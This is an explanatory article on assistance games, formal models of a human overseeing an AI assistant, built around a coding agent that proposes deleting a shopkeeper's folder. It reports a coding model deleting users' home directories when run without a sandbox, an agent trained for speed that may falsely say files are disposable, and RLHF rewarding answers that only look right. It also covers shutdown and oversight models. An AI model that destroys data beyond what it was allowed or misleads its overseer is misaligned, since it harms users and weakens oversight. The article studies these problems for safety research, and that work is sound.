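# Assistance games: formal models of a human overseeing an AI assistant

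## Why relying on an assistant needs a model, and the concepts the models use

Assistance games are mathematical models of a person and an AI assistant working on the same task, where the assistant tries to serve the person's goal without fully knowing what it is. In the standard version, both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Researchers use these models to work out when an assistant should act, when it should ask first, and when a person has good reason to accept a proposal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led much of the early work, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool of analysis, used to write down assumptions about an interaction and derive what follows from them.

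A shopkeeper who cannot read code lets a coding agent, an AI system that runs commands on her computer, look after her online shop. Her disk is nearly full. The agent proposes deleting a folder, says it holds only temporary files, and waits for a yes or no. When can she safely say yes?

In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (reposted in Willison 2026). In most cases, the users had given OpenAI's coding tool Codex full access to the machine, with no automatic review and no sandbox (which limits what a program can access). The model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the setting that points to the user's home directory, but deleted the home directory instead.

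### What a safe yes depends on

If the agent and the shopkeeper want the same outcome, she can treat its remark about the folder as honest, though perhaps mistaken. If training has rewarded the agent for closing tasks quickly, it may make the same remark regardless of what the folder contains. Shared goals are not enough, though, because honest mistakes can still do harm. Sottiaux attributed the deletions to such a mistake, but the files were still lost.

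It also matters what the human and the agent each know that the other does not. The shopkeeper knows that her accountant still needs last year's invoices, and the agent may not. The agent has read the scripts that write to the folder, which she could not understand. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a non-technical chief executive in the same position. Her coding agent proposes to rewrite the login module and has found a timing fault that the rewrite will expose. She will see the fault only as failed logins and complaints from users.

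Researchers have begun to measure how well people judge such proposals, and the results are poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. In a controlled study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had no files of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so the overall refusal rate may be lower than it would be on a real project. The decline within a session is harder to explain by these factors.

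Effort alone does not fix this. *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study of 36 people overseeing agents, found that participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. It also found that their confidence was about the same across tasks, although the rate at which they caught defects varied a good deal.

Checking the assistant's work takes time and effort. The shopkeeper can call a friend who programs, or restore a backup and compare, but she can't do that for each of a hundred requests a day and still run her shop. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval and 3% of the single commands, which suggests that people review requests more carefully when they are fewer and larger.

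Whether she should rely on the assistant therefore depends on whether the two want the same thing, what each of them knows, how well she judges, and how much effort a check takes. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. She can rely on an assistant she doesn't fully trust if its work is easy to check, and an informative assistant can be worth using even when checking is hard. To work out how much of one factor makes up for a lack of another, she has to quantify them.

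### The folder as a decision problem

Call the way things really are the **state**: either the folder is disposable or it holds something she needs. The **actions** are what each side can do. The agent can propose, delete or leave the folder alone; she can approve, refuse or check. A **message**, such as the remark about temporary files, changes nothing on the disk and matters only through what the other side comes to believe. The **reward** is a number that scores the outcome. Say that deleting a disposable folder earns 10, deleting a needed one costs 100, and leaving everything in place earns 0. (The figures are illustrative.)

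She does not see the state, so she acts on a **belief**, which assigns a probability to each possible state. If she believes the folder is needed with probability p, approving without checking has an average value of 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. This is positive only when p is below 1/11, so at p = 0.10 she should refuse.

The agent's message can change her belief through **Bayes' rule**, which reweights each possibility by how likely it made the evidence. Suppose the agent always reports "temporary files" when the folder is disposable, and reports the same thing by mistake for one needed folder in five. The probability that she needs the folder and gets this message is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability that the folder is disposable and she gets it is 0.90 × 1 = 0.90. After the message, her belief that she needs the folder is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%, and she should approve. If the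 agent were certain to send that message in either case, her belief would stay at 10% and she would still refuse. The message's credibility therefore depends on how the agent behaves when she needs the folder.

A check that always reveals the truth, at cost c, fits into the same sum:

| Her choice | Average reward before the message (p = 0.10) | Average reward after it (p ≈ 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
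| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Approve unseen | −1 | 7.6 |
| Check, then decide | 9 − c | 9.8 − c |

Before the message she should pay up to 9 for the check. Afterwards it is worth only about 2.2.

### From one decision to many

Most assistants act repeatedly, and each action changes what is possible next. The standard model for this is the **Markov decision process**, or MDP. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, define it by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. A **policy** specifies which action a player takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. For example, "approve whenever the agent reports temporary files"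 is a policy.

Many models give later rewards less weight, which is called **discounting**. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 100 ten steps from now counts as a loss of about 35 today. An assistant that plans this way will take risks with files that nobody opens until the tax return is due, because the harm from losing them comes late, so the choice of γ affects safety.

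A **partially observable Markov decision process**, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the player gets observations that carry some information about the state instead of seeing the state itself. It has to act on a belief about the state or on the whole history of its observations. The agent is in this position with the shopkeeper, whose values it can't see directly. If she refuses to let it delete a folder of product photographs, the refusal is evidence about what she values, and the agent should take it into account in its next proposal.

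A POMDP still has only one decision-maker and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Gori and colleagues argue that such a single-agent model leaves out strategic behaviour, such as a user doing something only to teach the assistant. With two decision-makers, the best policy for each depends on the other's policy. A **best response** is a policy that gets the most reward against a given policy of the other player. A pair of policies is a **Nash equilibrium** when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

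A Nash equilibrium can be bad even when the players want exactly the same thing. Suppose the agent knows for certain what the folder holds and can delete it only with her approval, and keep the 10% prior. In one equilibrium, the agent always reports "temporary files" and she always refuses. She is right to refuse because the report carries no information, and the agent gains nothing by reporting more carefully because she would refuse anyway. They earn 0. In another equilibrium, the agent reports "temporary files" only when that is true, she approves when she hears it, and they earn 9 on average. The second equilibrium is an **optimal policy pair**, meaning that no other pair of policies earns more in expectation.

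Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium. Not every Nash equilibrium is optimal, as the folder example shows. A game may also have several optimal pairs, for instance when two code words could each mean "safe", and then the players still have to settle on the same one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that an optimal pair represents the best the two could do with perfect coordination beforehand. A real user and a newly installed agent have not coordinated in this way, so they may do worse than a theorem about optimal pairs would predict.

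### A human who makes mistakes

Up to here the shopkeeper has calculated perfectly. The usual way to relax that is the **Boltzmann-rational** human, who chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). For two options A and B,

P(A) = exp(β × value of A) / (exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)).

If the better option is worth 1, the worse one 0, and β = 1, the better one gets e / (e + 1) = 2.718 / 3.718, or 0.73. She errs about one time in four. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, at β = 3 she is right 95% of the time, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. Only the difference in value counts, so options worth 101 and 100 also give 0.73. (Some papers turn the parameter upside down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, divide by β, so there β = 0 is the perfectly rational human. With β = 1 the two conventions agree.)

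The formula is convenient because an assistant can use it to infer the values that probably produced a person's choices. It also assumes that people err more often when little is at stake and rarely when much is. Anthropic's testers do not fit that assumption. With two options and any β of zero or more, a Boltzmann-rational human takes the better one at least half the time, but the testers took it 13.6% of the time. Random noise around correct values cannot produce that figure. More likely, many of them never took in the command and judged it by the run of harmless ones before it, so approving looked like the better option. They then had a false belief about the command, and may also have been unwilling to make the effort to check it. A model that attributes all human error to β would miss both problems.

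### Hidden goals, and what came after

The earliest models in this line focused on the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) treated assistance as a POMDP whose hidden state is that goal, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed the idea at length in a journal article of the same title. In their **hidden-goal MDP**, the user starts with one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but never the goal. The two take turns, and the user's goal determines the rewards. Each possible goal defines an ordinary MDP, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. Since the goal stays fixed, every move the user makes is evidence about it, so a good assistant has to remember all of them.

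*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) limits how many offers of help an assistant wastes compared with one that knew the user's goal, a number called its regret. The paper considers a restricted case in which the assistant offers help, such as opening a door, before each of the user's moves. The user always accepts an offer that suits the goal and can ignore any other without penalty. The paper's rule is to make the offer that suits the largest share, by prior probability, of the goals not yet ruled out. Each rejected offer then at least halves the probability of the goals that remain. With 1,024 equally likely folders, ten rejections leave at most one candidate, so the regret is at most ten. In general, the expected regret is no more than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of the initial uncertainty in bits. No rule could improve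 on this by much in every case, because in some problems any assistant wastes at least half as many offers as the bound for equally likely goals allows.

Fern and colleagues also tested such assistants with people in two game-like environments and on the task of finding folders on a computer desktop. In all three, the assistants substantially reduced the user's effort, and the folder assistant compared well with an earlier hand-coded one. The regret bound, however, depends on wrong offers being harmless, as when the assistant opens the wrong door. Halving the uncertainty with each mistake does not protect the shopkeeper if the first mistake is deleting the folder that holds her invoices.

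The user in a hidden-goal MDP is also part of the environment and follows a fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed this in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which makes the human a second player who may choose actions in order to teach. In 2017 the same four researchers published the off-switch game, which models when an assistant would let a human switch it off. Others relaxed, one at a time, the game's assumptions that both sides have exactly the same payoff, that human error takes the Boltzmann form, that there is one round, and that feedback takes no effort. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows, with an example about deleting files, and Emmons and colleagues studied partial observability in assistance games more generally. *The Oversight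 Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) then modeled repeated oversight. At every step the agent chooses between acting and asking while the human chooses between trusting and overseeing, with a penalty for using human attention. In 2026 Tong added private information on both sides, which is roughly the situation of the shopkeeper and her agent.

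## The basic assistance game: a shared goal that only the human knows

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the 2016 model that made the human a second player, grew out of **inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL), a method that observes someone's actions and infers the reward function that would make those actions the best ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with building an assistant this way. First, a robot that learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee should bring them coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person is just getting the task done, and someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. She doesn't stop to show where the spare coffee is, and the robot has no chance to ask what the steam button does.

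Their answer is a game in which the human's reward function scores both players, and in which that function contains a parameter θ that only the human sees. The full definition has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, visible to both players | What is on the disk |
| A^H and A^R | Actions of the human and of the assistant | She edits photographs or answers mail; the agent deletes a folder or leaves it |
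| T(s′; s, a^H, a^R) | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | A deleted folder stays deleted |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | She wants the old photographs, or she doesn't |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 10, −100 or 0 |
| P₀(s, θ) | The prior over starting states and θ, known to both | Even odds that she wants them |
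| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1 | How much next year's losses count today |

Both players see the whole state, and the only private information is what the human wants. The assistant therefore knows nothing that she doesn't. In this game, the coding agent's remark that a folder holds only temporary files would be useless, because the shopkeeper could see that for herself.

### One round of play

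The game begins with a state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. The human sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. In the general definition, the two players then choose their actions simultaneously, see what the other did, and move on to the next state. Turn-based games, which are easier to follow, are a special case in which the rules ignore one player's action at each step.

Suppose the shopkeeper edits a photograph on 80% of mornings if she wants to keep the folder of old product photographs, and on 10% if she doesn't. On the other mornings she answers mail.

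1. The human acts. This morning she answers mail.
2. The assistant updates its belief. She would do this with probability 0.2 if she wanted the photographs and 0.9 if she didn't, so the probability that she wants them falls from 0.5 to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%.
3. The assistant acts. At 18% the risk is still above 1/11, the level below which deletion pays, so it leaves the folder alone.
4. Both receive the same reward, here 0.

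After a second morning of mail, the assistant's belief that she wants the photographs drops to 4.7%, and deleting the folder has an average value of about 4.8. (Asking her would be better, but this small version has no such action.) If she did want the photographs, both players lose 100. The assistant can't learn θ from its rewards, because in the formal definition its policy takes past states and actions as inputs, not past rewards.

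The human has a reason to teach and the assistant to learn, even though the rules require neither, because a better-informed assistant raises the reward they share.

### Replacing two players with one planner

Planning for two players with private information is usually much harder than planning for one. Each player must track what the other believes, including what the other believes about it, and general algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their game is easier because it can be recast as a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

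Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. The human looks up her own θ and does what the rule prescribes. For the photographs there are four such rules:

- edit in either case,
- answer mail in either case,
- edit if she wants the photographs and answer mail if she doesn't,
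- the reverse.

Suppose she answers mail. If her policy is "answer mail in either case", the assistant learns nothing and its belief stays at 50%. If her policy is "edit if she wants them", it learns that the folder can go, and under the reverse policy it learns that the folder must stay. So to interpret an action, the assistant needs to know the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if θ were different.

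For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The coordinator's problem has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a state and a reward parameter. Therefore, some optimal policy pair needs no record of the past beyond the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The human can work out that belief because she has seen everything the assistant has seen.

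The coordinator's problem is slow to solve because there are so many rules. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules, and the coordinator must pair each with every action of the assistant. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a faster method that uses the human's full knowledge of the game.

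On the podcast TalkRL, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah described a simpler reduction that, like the hidden-goal MDP, treats the human as part of the environment. This yields the assistant's best response to one assumed human policy, but not the best policy for the human, which the coordinator also outputs.

A real shopkeeper has no coordinator, so she and the agent may settle on different codes. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a game in which a human demonstrates a task on ground without lava, and the assistant must later decide whether to enter an area with lava. Two routes are equally good for the demonstration, so the human's choice between them can signal whether lava is good or bad. Swapping the meanings of the routes gives a second code that works equally well if both use it. If the two use different codes, the assistant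 does the opposite of what the human wants, even though each is following a strategy from an optimal pair.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper has a small example in which the human does better by teaching than by doing her own job well. She and the assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the assistant initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. She moves once, making either 2 paperclips, 1 of each or 2 staples. The assistant sees what she made, then makes either 90 paperclips, 50 of each or 90 staples.

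If she were acting alone, she would compare the values of two clips (2θ), one of each (1) and two staples (2(1 − θ)). She would make two staples if θ were below 1/2 and two clips if it were above. One of each is never strictly the best option, and at exactly 1/2 all three tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert", meaning that she maximises her immediate reward and ignores what the assistant will learn from her choice.

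Suppose the assistant expects her to behave like that. If she makes two staples, it concludes that θ is below 1/2, with an average of 1/4. It will learn nothing more before it acts, and the reward is linear in θ, so it can plan as if θ were 1/4. It therefore makes ninety staples, which give an average reward of 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 22.5 for ninety clips. By symmetry, if she makes two clips, it makes ninety clips. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes the mixed batch, which gives a reward of 50, compared with 45 for either of the others.

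She can predict all this, so she is really choosing between three totals:

| She makes | The assistant makes | Total | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 clips | 90 clips | 92 clips | 92θ |

One of each beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446. It beats two clips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92, or about 0.554. When θ is between these values, she should make one of each.

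At θ = 0.49, for instance, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each. The assistant then makes the mixed batch, worth 50, instead of ninety staples, worth 45.9. Once the assistant knows that she does this, it still has no reason to change its responses. When she makes two staples, the average θ is now about 0.22 instead of 0.25, so ninety staples are still the best reply.

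The general theorem is that in some games, expert demonstration is not the human's best response to an assistant that expects it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain from teaching instead. In this game the gain is small, because teaching changes what the human does in only about one case in nine. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total from 69 to about 69.3.

The example works only because the two players have different abilities, which a peer reviewer asked Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about. If the human could make the same batches as the assistant, she would choose the mixed batch for θ between 4/9 and 5/9 even when working alone, and the assistant would need no further hint. But the theorem holds more widely than the example suggests, because teaching can also help when the players have the same moves.

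The paper's experiment is such a case. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, then the robot starts from a random square and moves on its own. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known location. The robot infers the weights, θ, by IRL. In the paper's illustration, an expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that spot is, while a human who is teaching the robot also visits a second area of high reward. To find such a teaching route, the researchers score each route by its total reward minus a penalty for the mismatch between the features it passes and those the robot would expect from someone with that θ.

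They tested 500 random values of θ in each condition. Regret here is the reward the robot loses by optimising the θ it inferred instead of the true one, and Hadfield-Menell gives the averages:

| | Regret, expert | Regret, teaching | Error in inferred rewards, expert | Error in inferred rewards, teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features | 11.3 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 features | 16.1 | 4.3 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

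With ten features, teaching cut the regret by almost three quarters but hardly improved the robot's estimate of the rewards. The robot seems to have learned mainly what mattered for its own moves. In a follow-up, teaching worked best when the robot assumed the human was moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many values of θ with the same perfect route.

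No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew what kind of inference the robot used. The same reviewer asked for a test on real data. The paper also predicts that experienced users of such systems will come to teach instead of demonstrating expertly. This is plausible, but a simulation can't establish it.

### Learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards

In the paperclips game the assistant learns first and acts afterwards, as in many plans for aligning AI. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive version in which developers run IRL on a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, then train an AI to maximise it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or **RLHF**, is a widely used related method. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they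 prefer, and developers train the AI to score well on the reward model.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues for merging the two stages. As Shah explained on TalkRL, a reward-learning system has one module that works out what the human wants and another that acts on the result. In an assistance game, a single planner does both, so the assistant can plan to learn about θ just as it plans its other actions. Reward learning is the special case of assistance in which all communication comes before any action.

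Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which filling she wants and finish the pie. Suppose the right pie is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and the three fillings are equally likely. A robot that has to choose the filling before it starts gets an average reward of 1/3, while one that plans to ask later gets 1, minus any penalty for the wait.

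The merged planner can also select questions whose answers are likely to affect its actions. A household robot whose only task is to learn θ might ask when Alice likes dinner and what colour she would paint her house. Both answers bear on her reward function, but only the first is likely to affect anything the robot does. The merged planner can also learn while it helps. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away, whereas a reward learner would watch her bake a whole pie and start helping the next time.

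Alternating ten steps of the learning module with ten of the acting module doesn't recover these benefits. The acting module still plans as if it will never learn more, so it has no reason to make a crust and wait.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove the incentives for deception that RLHF creates. A reward model trained on people's judgements can score an answer that only looks right as highly as one that is right. In an assistance game, the score depends on θ, so the coding agent gains nothing from persuading the shopkeeper to approve a deletion she would regret.

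These claims are about optimal players. Shah said that the 2020 paper is about whether the optimal agent is the one we want, not how to build it. He also distinguished how developers train a system from what the trained system does. RLHF is a training method, and in principle it could produce a system that waits, asks and adapts as the optimal assistant in an assistance game would. The argument against learning a reward first therefore applies to any system that learns a reward and only then acts on it, however that system was trained.

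### Is there a θ to learn?

So far the human has had a definite θ, and the assistant's only difficulty was finding it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no such θ may exist for human values in general. A reward function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct ranking. If Berlin is right, the "true" reward function that the assistant tries to estimate does not exist. More observation won't help, because the assistant's beliefs are only about which reward function the human has and can't include the possibility that she has none.

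The usual technical reply is to keep several objectives and discard only the options that are worse than another option on all of them. Spizzirri answers that the assistant still has to act, whether by weighing the objectives implicitly, picking arbitrarily, or asking the human every time, which doesn't scale. That is a fair point, but a person acting without an assistant faces much the same choice, and asking only about the hard conflicts takes far fewer questions than asking about everything. Theorists can also model such a person directly, with incomplete preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. How much this matters depends on the job. Spizzirri's example is content moderation, where free expression and safety constantly conflict. Few folders on the shopkeeper's disk raise such a conflict, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for bounded tools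 under outside monitoring.

People also change their minds, and a fixed θ can represent some of these changes because the reward depends on the state as well as θ, and the state can include the date. For example, the same θ can make invoices valuable until the tax return is filed and worthless afterwards. But it can't represent a change of mind that nothing in the visible state explains. The Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* reports that Hadfield-Menell has conceded clear mismatches between the model's assumptions about humans and reality.

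*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) replaces the fixed θ with one that may differ in each of T rounds. It also proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in what it calls the adaptive setting. Letting θ vary accounts for change but doesn't address Berlin's point, because the θ in each round still assigns a number to every pair of actions. Each θ also comes from a list fixed in advance.

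Spizzirri also objects to that list because AI systems create situations nobody had in mind when choosing the formal model. For example, a designer may teach an assistant to get the user's consent, meaning explicit approval, but the user later grows attached to the assistant and approves things she would otherwise have refused. The list may have no entry that captures what she would say about that. Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion mathematically in a simpler problem, where a robot receives orders and may depart from them. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot goes on choosing badly with positive probability, however long it learns. For an assistant with wide powers, I find no reply to this objection as good as the reply about changing preferences. The practical remedy is to leave the human able to correct the assistant.

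The human may also not know her own θ yet. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), she is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward, and the assistant sees only her choices. In simulations, assistants lowered the regret of all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. But an assistant that modeled the learner as an expert who makes small random errors could do worse than no assistant. So the game can still work when the human doesn't know what she wants, provided that the assistant's model of her accounts for this.

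*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) does not use θ. Its assistant tries to increase the human's **empowerment**, roughly the influence her actions have over what happens later. This avoids the harm that even a slightly wrong reward function can do. But if losing either of two folders would leave her with the same influence, the assistant has little basis for protecting the one she would hate to lose.

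### Does the game fit the way AI is trained?

Shah thinks AI systems should reason as assistance games suggest, but has chosen not to work on algorithms for solving them, partly because of the computation required. An optimal assistant keeps a probability for every reward function Alice might have and revises all of them whenever she acts, which Shah described on TalkRL as intractable. Laidlaw and colleagues agree that researchers had explored the games only in simple settings. They responded directly to this doubt by developing AssistanceZero, which replaces exact solution with a method designed to scale to more complex settings.

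Shah's other doubt, which a faster solver doesn't resolve, is about deep learning. Developers don't write a large neural network's reasoning. Training searches for a network that behaves well on the training inputs, and many different networks can do that. One might keep a belief about what the user wants and narrow it down by watching her. Another might have learned to ask before deleting anything, without any such belief. The two could act alike throughout training and then behave differently on a folder unlike any they had seen.

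One reply is to build the belief about θ into the system explicitly, as an assistance-game solver does, so that less of the reasoning is left to training. That requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people act on them, which are easier to write down for a kitchen than for everything a user might ask of a general-purpose agent. Another reply is to keep the usual training methods and use the game as a standard for behaviour. Developers can reward a system for making the crust first and asking about the filling later, and they can test whether it does so in unfamiliar kitchens. These tests give evidence about how the system behaves, but the theorems apply only if it maximises the shared reward under its belief about θ, which the tests don't establish.

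## How the assistant learns the goal from actions, replies and answers to questions

To infer the shopkeeper's goal θ from what she does and says, the assistant needs a model of her that gives the probability of each thing she might do or say for each goal she might have. If the model is wrong, its belief about the goal will be wrong too, however well the assistant plans afterwards.

### One action, two possible goals

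In the photograph example above, how often she edits pictures was an assumption. In a Boltzmann-rational model, such frequencies follow from what each action is worth to her. Suppose a morning of editing is worth 1 more to her than a morning of mail if she wants to keep the old photographs, and 1 less if she doesn't. With β = 1, she answers mail with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27 if she wants the photographs and 0.73 if she doesn't.

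This morning she answers mail. Starting from even odds, the agent's belief that she wants the photographs becomes

0.5 × 0.27 / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.73) = 0.27.

That is still above 1/11, so the agent leaves the folder alone.

The result depends heavily on β, because an assistant that overestimates how deliberately someone acts infers too much from little evidence. An assistant that assumes β = 3 expects her to answer mail with probability 0.05 if she wants the photographs and 0.95 if she doesn't. After the same morning of mail, it puts the chance that she wants them at 4.7% and deletes the folder. If her true β is 1, that chance is still 27%, and the deletion has an average value of 10 − 110 × 0.27, or about −20.

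### Actions chosen to be read

This calculation assumes that she behaves as she would if nobody were watching. Milli and Dragan call such a person **literal** in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). A **pedagogic** human chooses actions partly for what they reveal about her goal, like the woman who made one paperclip and one staple. A **pragmatic** assistant interprets her actions on the assumption that she is pedagogic.

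In their example, a robot watches someone take the pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person who may use the grass takes either route with equal probability. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes she is literal should believe with probability 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3 that the grass is forbidden. A pedagogic person who may use the grass always does, to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot that sees her on the pavement is therefore certain that the grass is forbidden.

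Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that the difference can determine whether the human gets what she wants at all. In their test case, a human and a robot build a shape from blocks, starting with two blocks stacked one on top of the other. The human adds one block, and then the robot adds another. Each block can go at the side or on top. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the score, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

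Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants the wide shape, and suppose she puts her block at the side. A perfectly rational person working alone would always do that for the wide shape, and half the time for the tall one. Ordinary inference, which assumes she acts as if alone, gives

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to 1/3. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, she can't get the wide shape whatever she does. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she is perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fisac prove a general version for two goals. If her move is one of k equally good moves for her true goal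 and one of m for the other, with k no larger than m, the belief can't rise above mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

Pragmatic inference adds two steps. The robot imagines a human who predicts how an ordinary, slightly error-prone robot would respond to each of her moves, and then it interprets her actual move as coming from that human. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, that robot would follow a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. It errs less after a top block because that move leaves no doubt about the goal. For the imagined human, the two openings are then worth:

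| She wants | Starting at the side | Starting on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape now has a reason to place the first block on top, although the order would make no difference if they were working alone. Placing the first block at the side is therefore evidence that the human wants the wide shape. As the human's own β grows, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape approaches 1 from any starting belief above 0.

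Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if this reasoning gives each goal moves that no other goal shares, and if making those moves yields as much reward as when the robot knows the goal from the start. They prove that in such a game one round of this reasoning produces an optimal policy pair for the whole game, however long it lasts. Their algorithm checks the condition and finds the policies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The paperclips game isn't action-separable, because it has only three opening moves for infinitely many values of θ.

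The block-building test was a calculation, with no human players. Over a range of starting beliefs, ordinary inference levelled off at 2b / (1 + b), while pragmatic inference continued towards certainty if the human was fairly precise. In the example with b = 0.2, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape to 31% if the human's β is 1, 53% if it is 3 and 71% if it is 5. A more precise imagined robot requires a more precise human, because someone who wants the tall shape then gains less by starting on top. For b below 1/3, the human's β has to grow exponentially with the imagined robot's.

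### When the assistant can only suggest

So far the assistant has acted on its belief, but many assistants can only propose an action, which the user accepts or replaces with what she would have done anyway. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) models this with an acceptance probability α and a fallback policy, which is the user's own habit.

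They show with a small example that suggesting the best action can do harm. In the shop, the shopkeeper might have a choice between keeping her accounts in the old spreadsheet, which is worth 0.5, and moving them to a new program. In the program, she would choose at random between a setting worth 1 and one worth −1. Left alone, she keeps the spreadsheet and earns 0.5.

The best plan is to move to the program and pick the right setting, so an assistant that ignores her habits suggests both steps. She moves to the program with probability α. Once there, she picks the right setting with probability α + (1 − α)/2, which makes the program worth α on average. Her overall average is

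(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α.

With α = 0.25 this is 0.44, less than she earns with no help. It exceeds 0.5 only when α is above 1/2. Each suggestion is correct by itself, but once she moves to the program, she needs the next piece of advice, which she will probably ignore.

The remedy is for the assistant to account for the user's habits when it plans. Dieckow and Murena do this by solving a modified MDP in which the user takes the suggested action with probability α and her fallback action otherwise. In the example, the assistant should suggest the spreadsheet when α is below 1/2. They prove that suggestions chosen this way never leave the user worse off on average than she would be alone, provided the assistant has the right α and fallback.

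A new assistant knows neither, so their method starts with a belief over both and updates it after every suggestion. The probability that she does what the assistant suggested is α plus (1 − α) times the probability that she would have done it anyway. The probability of any other action is (1 − α) times its probability under her habit. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and her habit would produce the suggested action half the time. If she does as suggested, the probability that α is 0.8 rises only from 50% to 60%, because she might have done the same without advice. If she does something else, it falls to 20%.

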